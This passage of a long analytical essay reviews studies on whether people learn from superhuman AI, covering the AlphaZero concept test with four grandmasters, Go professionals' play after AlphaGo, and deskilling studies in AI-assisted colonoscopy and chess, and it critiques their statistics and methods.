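However, students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did. They must therefore have learned something generally useful as well as the specific concept, perhaps because the prototypes came from positions that are difficult to judge.

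The student was also a weak player. In the published graphs, it is a version of AlphaZero taken after 16,000 training steps. When McGrath and colleagues played a network at that stage against one with 32,000 steps, it lost all 100 games. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who worked on their paper, found the weaker network's understanding of piece values crude. If the two papers count training steps the same way, passing this filter shows that a beginner can learn from the examples, but it is little evidence that a grandmaster has anything to learn from them.

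The second filter, novelty, was meant to deal with that. The researchers ran AlphaZero's network on 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and the same number from AlphaZero's own games, and recorded the activations. They counted the independent directions in each set of activations, a number called its rank. In layer 19, near the end of the network, the rank was 7,857 for grandmasters' games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's. In the layer that produces the move probabilities, the ranks were 6,544 and 6,771. The raw inputs had ranks of 730 and 728, so AlphaZero's positions were not more varied to begin with. The researchers took the higher ranks in the two layers as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain some concepts that human games lack, and searched those layers.

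To test whether a concept was new, the researchers tried to rebuild its vector from the main directions in human games and, separately, from those in AlphaZero's games. Suppose the vector is (0.6, 0.8), the main direction in human games is (1, 0) and the main direction in AlphaZero's games is (0.8, 0.6). The closest multiple of the human direction is (0.6, 0), which leaves an error of 0.8. The closest multiple of AlphaZero's direction leaves an error of only 0.28, so this concept would count as new. In practice, the researchers used many directions and varied how many, keeping a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error for every number they tried.

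This filter removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 original vectors, 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

The novelty filter only compares games, though, so an idea that grandmasters already understand could pass as new if they rarely play it. They may avoid it because it is risky against a human opponent, or few games may offer the chance to use it.

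### A bishop move that provokes a pawn

One of the puzzles illustrates the surviving concepts. White has to choose a ninth move, and the grandmaster who received the puzzle chose 9.Be3, which puts a bishop on e3 (column e, row 3). This natural move brings a piece into play and helps control the centre.

AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5, which puts the same bishop further forward. Black can attack it by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3, where the grandmaster wanted it. Each side has used one extra move, so the position is the same as after 9.Be3, with Black to move, except that the pawn is now on h6.

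That pawn is one of those that will shelter Black's king. In the line AlphaZero calculated, Black moves the king behind these pawns, the players exchange pieces in the centre, and White's queen captures a pawn there. Black then moves a knight, which opens a bishop's attack on the queen. White captures the knight instead of rescuing the queen. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White takes the bishop.

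White has given up a queen, usually counted as nine points, for a knight and a bishop, usually counted as six together. Schut and colleagues say White is now better anyway because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable. The same sacrifice would lose the game if the pawn were still on h7.

Black can avoid this line, but the pawn on h6 can be a problem in other lines too. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* (2024), a post by the blogger jk_182 on the chess site lichess.org, points out that after 9.Be3 Black can get a good position by exchanging knights and preparing to advance a different pawn. That advance is weaker when Black has a pawn on h6.

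Schut and colleagues acknowledge that players already know the idea of provoking a weakness, but think that combining it with a queen sacrifice that pays off slowly may be new. In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move and later gives up a pawn beside the white king, which players normally try to keep safe. The same grandmaster missed both ideas.

### The test with four grandmasters

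The researchers worked with four players who hold or have held a world championship title. The article doesn't name them, but *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* lists Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik, at least, was already familiar with AlphaZero, having analysed games between its different versions for McGrath and colleagues.

Each player worked on three or four concepts, different from those of the other players, in three phases:

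1. The player tried to solve four puzzles per concept.
2. The player studied the same puzzles together with AlphaZero's lines of play.
3. The player tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts.

Nobody described the concepts to the players or told them which puzzles belonged together. Schut and colleagues chose this method because it resembles ordinary chess training and avoids the risk of a misleading explanation. They divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random, so neither set should have been easier on average.

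| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The article gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would be right for 7 of 16.)

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 25 to 47 percent. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. On the concept behind the bishop puzzle, the player's score rose from zero to two out of four. The players called some of the ideas clever and very interesting, but after seeing one solution, a player said it was "hard to spot".

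### How reliable is the improvement?

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. The average is correct, since 11 more puzzles over 13 concepts is 0.85, but the standard error can't be the ordinary one across concepts. Neither the main text of the article nor the earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023), explains how they calculated it.

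The following check is not in either paper. The ordinary standard error is the standard deviation of the changes divided by √13, so 0.12 would require a standard deviation of about 0.43. The changes can't be that similar, because they are whole numbers and some went up while others went down. The narrowest spread that fits the published results is:

- five concepts up by 2
- three concepts up by 1
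- three concepts unchanged
- two concepts down by 1

These add up to 11. Their standard deviation is 1.14, so the standard error is at least 0.32, more than twice the published figure.

In the best case, the standard error is 0.32 and the gain is still significant (p-value of about 0.02). But if one concept had gone up by 3 and another down by 2, with small adjustments elsewhere to keep the total at 11, the p-value would be just over 0.05. The calculation also treats the 13 concepts as independent, although a player who was tired in the first phase, or found a better approach in the third, would have affected the scores on three or four concepts at once. Counting players instead of concepts gives a p-value of about 0.045, but this is based on only four players.

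One player accounts for five of the 11 extra puzzles solved. The other players went from solving 13 of 40 (33 percent) to 19 of 39 (49 percent). The improvement is probably more than luck, but there are too few data to estimate its size, and far too few to tell which concepts the players learned. Schut and colleagues call the test with people preliminary in their abstract, and they describe the work as a proof of concept that would need a larger study to support statistical conclusions.

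### Concepts, or a distrust of obvious moves

Even if the improvement is real, the players may not have learned the concepts. The researchers compared student networks taught with prototypes against networks taught with random positions, but they didn't run a similar comparison with the grandmasters. The players might have improved just as much after studying any 12 difficult puzzles from AlphaZero.

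The grandmasters could have improved by learning that the obvious move is usually wrong. Suppose a player sees three reasonable moves in every puzzle, one natural and two strange, and AlphaZero's move is always one of the strange ones. If the player always picks the natural move, they will score zero. After studying the solutions, they could rule out that move, guess between the other two and score 50 percent on average without understanding any of the plans behind the moves.

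The selection of puzzles makes this more likely. The concepts came from positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed, and the researchers kept a concept only if the student's first choice was usually wrong on that concept's prototypes. Natural moves were therefore probably wrong more often in the puzzles than in ordinary games.

Schut and colleagues call this possibility priming. They accept that it may explain part of the improvement, but argue that top players are harder to prime than others because they routinely look for non-obvious ideas. This is plausible for serious games, but the players found AlphaZero's move in only a quarter of the puzzles before the lesson, so a general hint could still have helped a lot despite their usual habits.

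Since each player studied different concepts, the researchers could have separated the two explanations without recruiting anyone else by adding puzzles for another player's concepts to each player's final test. A general distrust of obvious moves would raise scores on both sets of puzzles, while learning a concept would mainly raise the score on the player's own set.

Using AlphaZero's move as the right answer is also a problem when a position has several good moves. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points and compared the networks on a well-known opening where many experts consider two replies equally good. Two networks gave one reply a probability of about 90 percent, and the other two gave the other reply more than 85 percent. These probabilities were from before any search, but they show that a single version of AlphaZero can strongly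 favour one of two nearly equal moves. A grandmaster who chose the other move would get no credit. Ignoring lines that the search rated about equally should have removed some of these cases, though perhaps not all.

The scores therefore measure how often the players agreed with AlphaZero. Agreement with a program this strong usually indicates good play, but the study didn't test whether the players later evaluated positions more accurately or won more games.

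### New concepts or new combinations

The post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* explains the missed moves differently. Its author thinks players often know the relevant concept and notice it in the position, but reject the right move because they miss something several moves later. On this view, AlphaZero finds the move because it calculates better.

The bishop puzzle fits this explanation quite well. Any grandmaster knows that a bishop on g5 may provoke a pawn to h6. To see why that matters here, a player has to calculate as far as the queen sacrifice and notice that whether it works depends on the position of that one pawn. Schut and colleagues deliberately left computing power out of their definition of superhuman knowledge, but their test can't rule out its influence, because a player can miss a move through weaker calculation as easily as through lacking a concept. But if calculation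 were the whole explanation, studying a few puzzles should not have helped much, unless the players learned from them where to look.

The concept is also hard to define. Schut and colleagues describe it as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to reach longer-term and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of a piece. That description would fit many good chess moves, and they concede that it may not be clear what the two example puzzles have in common. To help explain the concept, they drew a graph linking it to ones that people have named, including gaining space and recapturing pieces.

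In the online discussion of *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, one reader could not see how the two puzzles were related. Jk_182 answered that the concept was "kind of a mixture" of easier ones. The reader had hoped for an idea that was missing from chess teaching but would be obvious once pointed out.

Schut and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that any description in words will resemble existing concepts because the words already refer to them, and that a truly new concept might need a new term. This is fair, but it makes novelty hard to test. If nobody can state a concept, the evidence that it is a single concept has to come from people who learn it and apply it to new cases. The study had only about four test puzzles per concept, so it provides very little of that evidence.

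The researchers give a more modest account of how AlphaZero differs from people. They suggest that human players learn which concepts usually matter in each kind of position and stop considering the others. AlphaZero gives less weight to counting pieces and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. If the researchers are right, much of what AlphaZero could teach grandmasters is when to use ideas they already have. That would still be worth learning, and easier to put into words than an entirely new concept.

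*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) notes that Schut and colleagues analysed only standard chess. It studied a different network, which plays without search and is rated 2750 in standard chess, the level of a top grandmaster. In Chess960, where the pieces start in shuffled positions, the network's play fell close to amateur level. AlphaZero may not share this weakness, since it was trained differently and uses search. But the result shows that a network can play extremely well using knowledge that depends on familiar positions, and nobody has checked whether the concepts taught to the grandmasters would help in unfamiliar ones.

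Research continues, and *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) cites both McGrath's and Schut's papers, but as of October 2026 no one appears to have repeated the test on grandmasters or run it with a comparison group. AlphaZero's owner has not released the program's code, and the players' individual answers are private. But Schut and colleagues published all the puzzles from the human test, so another group could give them to more players without access to AlphaZero.

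## Whether Go professionals learned from AlphaGo or copied it

After 2016, professionals in the board game Go began to study with programs far stronger than any human. Unlike the training of Schut's four grandmasters, this was not a designed experiment, and it involved many more players. Archives recorded the moves they later played in tournaments. Players may not consult a program during a professional game, so any improvement has to come from what they remember or understand. It is hard to tell which, because a player who has memorised a program's moves can play the same opening as one who understands the ideas behind them.

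### Move 37 and the new openings

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol. Lee and other experts expected him to win all five, but he lost 4–1.

At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above a white stone on the fourth. Players had learned to avoid this because it lets the opponent secure territory along the edge.

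The programs had a more lasting effect on how professionals open the game. Players usually start in the corners, where the edges of the board form part of the boundary around their territory. A common first move is the point where the fourth lines from two edges cross. This leaves room for an opponent to invade the corner where the third lines cross. Teachers used to warn against invading early, since the invader gains only a small corner while the other player builds a strong wall facing the centre. AlphaGo's successors often invaded within the first few moves, and professionals started doing it too.

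In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) measured how far such changes went by recording the first eight alternating moves in a corner in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. Players have refined the established sequences, called joseki, over centuries so that neither side gains an advantage. The most common sequence after 2017 had almost never appeared before, but it soon made up 18.7 percent of the total, and the old favourites quickly fell out of use.

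Professionals could not study with AlphaGo, because DeepMind had published only a scientific article about its method. The first strong program they could use was Leela, which adopted a similar method in February 2017. Leela Zero followed a few months later. On the Elo scale, older Go programs scored below 2,000, the best humans about 3,800, and the new programs well over 4,000.

Professionals used to learn by reviewing tournament games with other people. According to *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), Go programs then replaced people as their tutors. These programs typically show three to five good moves, the chance of winning after each, and the next few moves they predict. They don't explain why a move is good, so players have to work that out themselves or do without an explanation.

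### Better moves after 2016

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) is the main attempt to separate learning from memorising. It analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game.

They scored every move with KataGo, another program that plays far better than people:

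quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

A move scores 97 if it gives the player a 49 percent chance of winning when KataGo's choice would give 52 percent. After allowing for differences between players, Shin and colleagues found that move quality changed little over the 66 years to 2016, then rose sharply.

They also measured novelty. In each game, they found the first move at which the sequence of moves so far matched no earlier game in the archive, and subtracted that move's number from 60. A game that first differed at move 10 therefore scored 50. These scores should fall over time, because a growing archive makes it harder to be original. They did fall for decades, but rose sharply after 2016.

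### Testing for memorisation

Shin and colleagues ran three tests to see whether memorising could explain the rise in quality. They considered two ways of memorising, learning a program's sequences by heart and learning its best move for each likely position.

One test left out every move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40 percent of the data. If players had only memorised the best moves, the remaining moves should not have improved, but they did.

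This is weaker evidence than it looks. Programs show several good moves at once, so a player could memorise one that KataGo doesn't rank first. Leaving out moves that match KataGo's can also make players seem to improve on the rest when they haven't. Suppose a player used to miss KataGo's move equally often in two kinds of position, losing 5 points of win rate in one and 1 point in the other, an average of 3. If the player memorises KataGo's moves for the first kind, those positions drop out of the analysis and the average loss falls to 1 point, even though the player is no better at the second kind.

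Shin and colleagues also examined later moves. By move 21, 99 percent of games were already unlike any earlier game, so players could not have memorised an answer for the whole board. The researchers divided the first 60 moves into groups of ten and found that quality had risen for moves 21 to 50 as well as for the first 20.

This is the best of the three tests, and it makes it very unlikely that players were replaying whole games from memory. But Go players memorise sequences one corner at a time, and eight moves in each of the four corners account for 32 moves. A player who knows 20 sequences for every corner can combine them in 20⁴, or 160,000, ways, without counting variations in the order of play. Most of those boards would be absent from the archive, even if the player had memorised every sequence on them. Choosing a sequence that suits the rest of the board takes judgement, so improvement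 at this stage could be a mixture of memory and understanding.

Memorising could also improve later moves indirectly. Choi and colleagues found that after the programs came out, professionals spent less time on corner sequences and more time on later stages of the game. The extra time may help players find better moves even if they haven't absorbed any of a program's ideas.

In the last of the three tests, Shin and colleagues examined how players replied when an opponent first departed from KataGo's preferred line. A player who had memorised only that line would have no prepared answer, but these replies had improved too.

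Most of these replies probably came very early in the game. If every move had the same 40 percent chance of matching KataGo's choice, 94 percent of opponents would depart from the line within their first three moves. The real chance surely varies from move to move, but departures that early are often ordinary opening moves that professionals know well. Programs also let players look up the best answer to any move, including a bad one. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in 2020, has said he uses a program to predict his opponents' early moves.

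Shin and colleagues conclude only that memorisation can't explain all of the improvement, which seems right. The tests don't show how much it does explain. To find out, researchers could start games with a few stones in random places, so that the usual corner sequences no longer work. They could then compare two groups of professionals who had similar rankings in 2015, those who study heavily with programs and those who use them less.

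### What the novel moves contributed

The title of the Shin paper suggests that AI improved decisions by making players more original. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Marc Lanctot, one of AlphaGo's developers, similarly attributes the improvement in human play to the creative moves of superhuman programs. But the body of the Shin paper leaves open whether novelty caused the improvement.

The evidence comes from a regression that compares each game's first unprecedented move with all the other moves, before and after the arrival of superhuman programs. It adjusts for the player and the move number. The estimates give the following averages, in percentage points of win rate, with other moves before the change set to zero:

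| | Before | After | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Novel moves | −0.608 | 0.505 | 1.113 |

Before the programs, novel moves (those not in the record of earlier games) were 0.608 points worse than other moves. The gap then shrank by 0.515 points, so novel moves were still 0.093 points worse.

Novel moves are also too rare to explain much of the improvement directly, since by this definition each game has at most one. If every game contributes 60 moves, the novel ones account for about 3 percent of the total gain in quality, even though each improved nearly twice as much as an ordinary move. They could still have helped indirectly, for example if a willingness to try new moves also led players to question familiar ones.

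A player may find a novel move with a program at home and later play it from memory in a tournament. Shin and colleagues checked for this in two ways. When they kept only the novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice, players still departed from previously recorded games earlier than before. The trend also hardly changed when they added 600,000 moves from a program's games against itself to the archive, as if they dated from just before 2016, and recalculated which human moves were new.

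The second check would catch players who copied games between programs. It could easily miss a line that a professional had explored by trying human moves and looking at the program's replies, since a program playing itself might never reach that line.

### Who improved, and when in the game

A second study, *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023; published in the *Strategic Management Journal* in 2025), covers the years around the release of Leela. It compares the first 30 moves of 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019, a total of 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals, with Leela Zero's best suggestions. It also counts errors, defined as moves that left the player's chance of winning at least 10 percentage points lower than after the player's previous move, and records each player's largest drop in a game.

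| Per player, first 30 moves of a game | Before February 2017 | Reduction afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per move | 2.47 points | 0.756 points (about 31%) |
| Number of errors | about 0.16 | 0.055 (34%) |
| Largest drop | about 6.5 points | 1.43 points (22%) |

(The last two starting values are worked out from the published reductions.)

Each player makes 15 of the first 30 moves, so a gain of 0.756 points per move could add up to about 11 points. The estimated gain was about 0.2 points in the first quarter after Leela's release and grew by roughly 0.12 points every quarter after that. We would expect such gradual growth if players were studying, whether they were learning principles or memorising sequences.

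Players at all levels improved. The weakest professionals reduced their average loss by up to 49 percent and the strongest by up to 45 percent. Players under 27 improved by about 0.2 points per move more than older players, although the two groups had been similar before the release. Choi and colleagues suggest that younger players were more willing to trust the programs and better at using them.

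The improvement was concentrated in the opening. The younger players' extra gain averaged 0.203 points over the first 30 moves but 0.050 points over the first 180. If all the games lasted that long, about two-thirds of the extra gain came from the first 30 moves, and the other 150 moves averaged about 0.02 points each. These figures may understate later progress, because once one player is clearly winning, even a serious mistake can barely change the win rate.

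Choi and colleagues offer uncertainty as one explanation. With few stones on the board, there are many possible moves, and players used to rely on convention, so the programs had more to correct. An earlier draft, *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021), adds a simpler reason. Someone who plays 100 practice games against a program will see similar openings in all of them, but each late position only once.

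Repetition on this scale helps a player memorise as well as understand. Two other analyses of professional games, *PGD* (2022) and *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)* (2022), found that agreement with a program's preferred moves rose sharply for the first 50 moves and much more slowly for later moves. Both describe the change in the opening as imitation and say that later stages are hard to imitate.

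Choi and colleagues found the same rise in exact matches and treat it as evidence that players learned from the programs. The rise is good evidence that the moves came from the programs, but it doesn't show whether players understood them, because copying would also produce exact matches. The share of moves among the program's top three and top five suggestions rose as well, so players may have seen on a screen some of the moves that Shin and colleagues counted as different from KataGo's choice.

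### Were the programs responsible?

The quality of play rose soon after the programs appeared, but that doesn't prove they caused the rise. The long series from 1950 has no group of professionals whom the programs could not have influenced. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't have one either, and instead compare groups that probably used the programs to different degrees.

They compared younger players with older ones, and also compared players from different countries. DeepMind held AlphaGo's public matches in South Korea and China but none in Japan, where people also searched for the program much less often. According to the 2021 draft, players from all three countries made moves of similar quality before Leela's release, and Chinese and Korean players then improved by 0.23 to 0.32 points per move more than Japanese players. Since older and Japanese players also used the programs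 to some extent, these differences should understate the full effect. But attributing the differences to the programs assumes that nothing else changed more for young, Chinese or Korean players at the same time, such as coaching quality or the number of strong opponents they faced.

The researchers found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program much weaker than professionals. This suggests that the programs' strength mattered and that extra practice alone was not enough.

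A 2023 chess study by Gaessler and Piezunka, as summarised by Choi and colleagues, offers a cleaner comparison. Players in Western Europe could buy chess computers from 1977, but Soviet players could not until 1989. Access to the computers improved people's play, but only if they were weaker than the machines. The computers served mostly as practice opponents, so the result supports the view that people improve by training with a machine, but it doesn't show that they can learn ideas from it that no human already knew.

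Other changes may also have affected play. The average age of professionals had been falling for decades, and the number of recorded games had grown. Many tournaments moved online during the pandemic, which overlaps with the last two years of Shin's data but began after Choi's data end in 2019. None of these changes fits the timing as well as the arrival of the programs does. They are more reason to doubt the size of the effect than its existence.

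Using a program as the judge creates a harder problem. KataGo and Leela Zero learned in much the same way as the programs that professionals study, so a player who adopted those programs' move preferences would score higher even without playing better. Such preferences can be strong even between two nearly equal moves, as with McGrath's four AlphaZero networks. An average gain of well under one point per move could partly reflect them. KataGo also badly misjudges certain unusual positions.

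The main reply is that these programs beat professionals easily, so moving towards their choices should usually mean playing better. Results of games between people offer some support. Younger players won 53.1 percent of their games against older players in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5 percent from 2017 to 2019. However, better early moves accounted for only about a fifth of younger players' estimated extra wins. The rest could come from better play later in the game or from causes unrelated to the programs. Every game has a winner and a loser, so win rates can show that one group has improved relative to another, but not that everyone has improved.

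### A change of style that began earlier

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) complicates the timing. It measures strategic tension, or how many unsettled parts of the board depend on each other at once. The researchers used KataGo, which predicts who will end up controlling each point. They repeatedly added a stone at a random empty point and recorded which groups of stones and disputed areas changed together in KataGo's predictions. They combined these links into one number for each position and added up the averages over the first 200 moves.

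Tension in professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007. It began to rise around 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has stayed above its old level. AlphaGo can't explain the first eight years of the rise. Cerioli and colleagues point to early search programs such as Crazy Stone, but these played far below professional level, and Choi and colleagues found no benefit from Crazy Stone even in 2015. Professionals may have been moving towards more complicated games independently of the programs, and the strong programs may then have accelerated the trend. The timing is less of a problem for crediting AlphaGo with the rise in move quality, because Shin's series shows little improvement before 2016.

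General improvement doesn't easily explain the change in style either. Among ordinary players, tension falls as skill increases, because beginners create many crowded fights that stronger players avoid. Professionals' games have instead become more tense, and closer to those of the strong programs.

Copying openings could raise tension later in the game too, because a memorised opening can leave several areas unsettled for a long time. So although the measure covers 200 moves, it does not by itself show that professionals learned more than openings. In balanced positions, human error rates still climb through the late middle game, while the programs' rates seem to stay low. Professionals appear to have adopted the kind of position the programs play without matching their skill at handling it.

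### More novelty and less variety

Choi and colleagues found that the four most common corner sequences made up between 8 and 13 percent of those played before 2017, and that their share then rose to as much as 37 percent.

The researchers also calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all the shares. It rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, so variety fell as much as if professionals had gone from playing 200 sequences equally often (200 × 0.005² = 0.005) to playing 20 equally often (20 × 0.05² = 0.05).

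This and the rise in novelty that Shin and colleagues found can both be true, because the two studies make different comparisons. Shin's measure compares a game with all earlier games, while Choi's compares players with their contemporaries. If professionals abandon the old sequences and nearly all adopt the same few new ones, their games will depart from past games early and still resemble each other.

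The strongest players converged most. In 2021, the ten leading sequences made up 66.8 percent of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6 percent of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues argue that because the programs don't explain their moves, only very skilled players can understand the new sequences well enough to use them fully. This is plausible, since a player who doesn't know why a sequence works will struggle when an opponent departs from it. But top professionals also have more reason to prepare thoroughly and face opponents who have prepared the same lines, so they might converge even if they understood the moves no better than others. Adopting a sequence is also not the same as improving. In the other study, the weakest professionals reduced their losses slightly more than the strongest.

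### AlphaZero's ideas in tournament chess

AlphaZero's influence on chess is harder to trace. Chess programs had been stronger than the best players for years before it appeared, so there was no sudden change like the one in Go. Because AlphaZero isn't public, professionals have mostly studied with other programs, some of which adopted similar methods. Chess writers often credit AlphaZero with popularizing the idea of pushing the pawn in front of a rook far up the board early in the game. But players had done this before, and those who do it today may have learned it from any of several programs or from another person.

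The evidence on chess style is about AI in general. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) reports a survey of chess experts in which 60 percent agreed that heavy reliance on AI had made players' styles less diverse. The survey recorded impressions and did not measure games, but *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that online players with more AI feedback also chose less varied openings as a group. Nobody tracked whether Schut's four grandmasters used the ideas from their puzzles in tournaments afterward. Researchers could look for those ideas in their later games and compare these with games by grandmasters who had never seen the puzzles.

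## Whether the skill remains when the machine is taken away

Go professionals play tournaments without a program but keep studying with one between events. Their tournament games show how well they play unaided, but not how long the improvement from that study would last if they lost access to the programs.

A machine can be a teacher, an aid or a substitute. Experts who learn from a teacher are still better at the task after the machine is taken away. An aid helps them only while they are using it, and their own skill stays the same. A substitute does part of the task for them, and they get worse at that part.

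*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 685 patients of a program that marks possible growths in the bowel. The program raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a type of growth that can become cancer from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. Because the higher figure was measured with the program running, it can't show whether the doctors were learning from the marks, merely using them, or forgetting how to search without them. To find out, researchers have to remove the program and test the doctors on new cases after a delay.

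| Role of the machine | Results while it is running | Unaided results on new cases, after a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | usually better | better than before |
| Aid | better | the same as before |
| Substitute | better or the same | worse than before |

The delay before testing matters because people may forget a lesson within weeks. A comparison group also matters because trainees improve with experience and working conditions change.

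An expert's unaided results may fall because the expert has lost the ability, or because they have got used to waiting for the machine's marks and stopped looking as carefully. Careless looking should be much quicker to correct.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

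*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided colonoscopies at four Polish centres from about three months before and about three months after they introduced a polyp-marking program in late 2021. It left out each centre's first 100 procedures after the change. The centres were in a trial that randomly switched the program on for some days and off for others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years of experience.

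| Period | Program | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | none | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors came to rely too much on the program and were less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which people moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when a program was marking polyps.

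But the random switching allows a fair comparison only between days with and without the program. The comparison between the two periods is observational, and other things changed besides the program. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, says that tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, so they couldn't check this. They also didn't know why 37 percent of the patients had been referred.

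The last row of the table complicates the explanation that doctors lost skill. Even with the program on, they found adenomas in fewer patients than before it arrived, though this difference was not statistically significant. They may have lost so much skill that the program couldn't make up for it. Alternatively, new patients or heavier workloads may have lowered detection on all days, and the program may then have raised it slightly when it was on. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

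The fall was also uneven. The rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent for the five female endoscopists and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent for the 14 men. By a rough calculation, the women account for about two-thirds of the total fall, although they did only about a quarter of the procedures. Rates fell furthest at the centres where they were initially highest, which Budzyń and colleagues say could be regression to the mean, since a group that scores unusually high partly by luck will tend to score lower next time. The number of advanced adenomas, which carry a higher risk of cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but they are too rare for this to be very reassuring.

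Osmani also doubts that doctors with almost three decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, call the change "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors practise less of what a tool does reliably and turn their attention to something else, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this harmless unless the tool fails and nobody can work without it, so they want hospitals to schedule regular practice with the tool off. In a published reply, three of the researchers who ran the study say they designed it to generate hypotheses.

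### Two studies that found no loss

A later Norwegian trial came closer to the right test. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had a polyp-marking program, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The procedures in the third phase took place, on average, four to six months after the assisted ones. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

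| | Before | With the program | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while the program was on, but after it was removed they did no better than at the start, in an analysis that allowed for differences between doctors. The raw figures, in which they kept more than half of the gain, are misleading because three of the seven doctors did only 14 to 25 procedures each in the last phase, and these three had found fewer polyps than most of the others from the beginning. The detection rate of the other four went from 37.5 percent to 38.8 percent.

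Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7 percent lower after removal than before, with a confidence interval from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher. The trial is therefore evidence against a loss as large as the Polish estimate of 31 percent, though it can't exclude a smaller one. The program also hadn't helped these doctors while it was on, so they may never have relied on it much. All 13 doctors went through the phases in the same order, without a comparison group. The inexperienced doctors would normally have improved over two years of practice, which could have hidden some loss.

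A longer study also found no decline. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years and analysed more than 4,700 colonoscopies. Doctors who already found adenomas in at least 25 percent of patients got better at unaided procedures after the centre introduced the program. The others neither improved significantly nor got worse. The researchers included the program's developers, and the centre may not be typical.

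Together, the three studies give little reason to think that experienced doctors quickly lose the ability to find polyps. Sánchez classes the Polish result as a "signal", meaning one that rests on a single study or on a design open to other explanations, and that description still seems fair.

### Chess players who choose to get feedback

The colonoscopy programs mark polyps while the doctor is still searching. A teacher would more often wait for the learner's attempt and then correct it, as chess programs do when players review a finished game. *Who Benefits from AI?*, by Christoph Riedl and Eric Bogert, examines such reviews on lichess.org, where players can use the program Stockfish to rate every move and show better ones. If players don't cheat, each later game is close to an unaided test on new positions.

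Riedl and Bogert analysed 403,010 games that 52,251 people played against bots. The site records whether a game was reviewed but not by whom, so they chose games against bots, where the reviewer was probably the one human player. People reviewed 15 percent of the games. The chance of a review was 21 percent after a win and 11 percent after a loss. Stronger players were more willing to review their losses.

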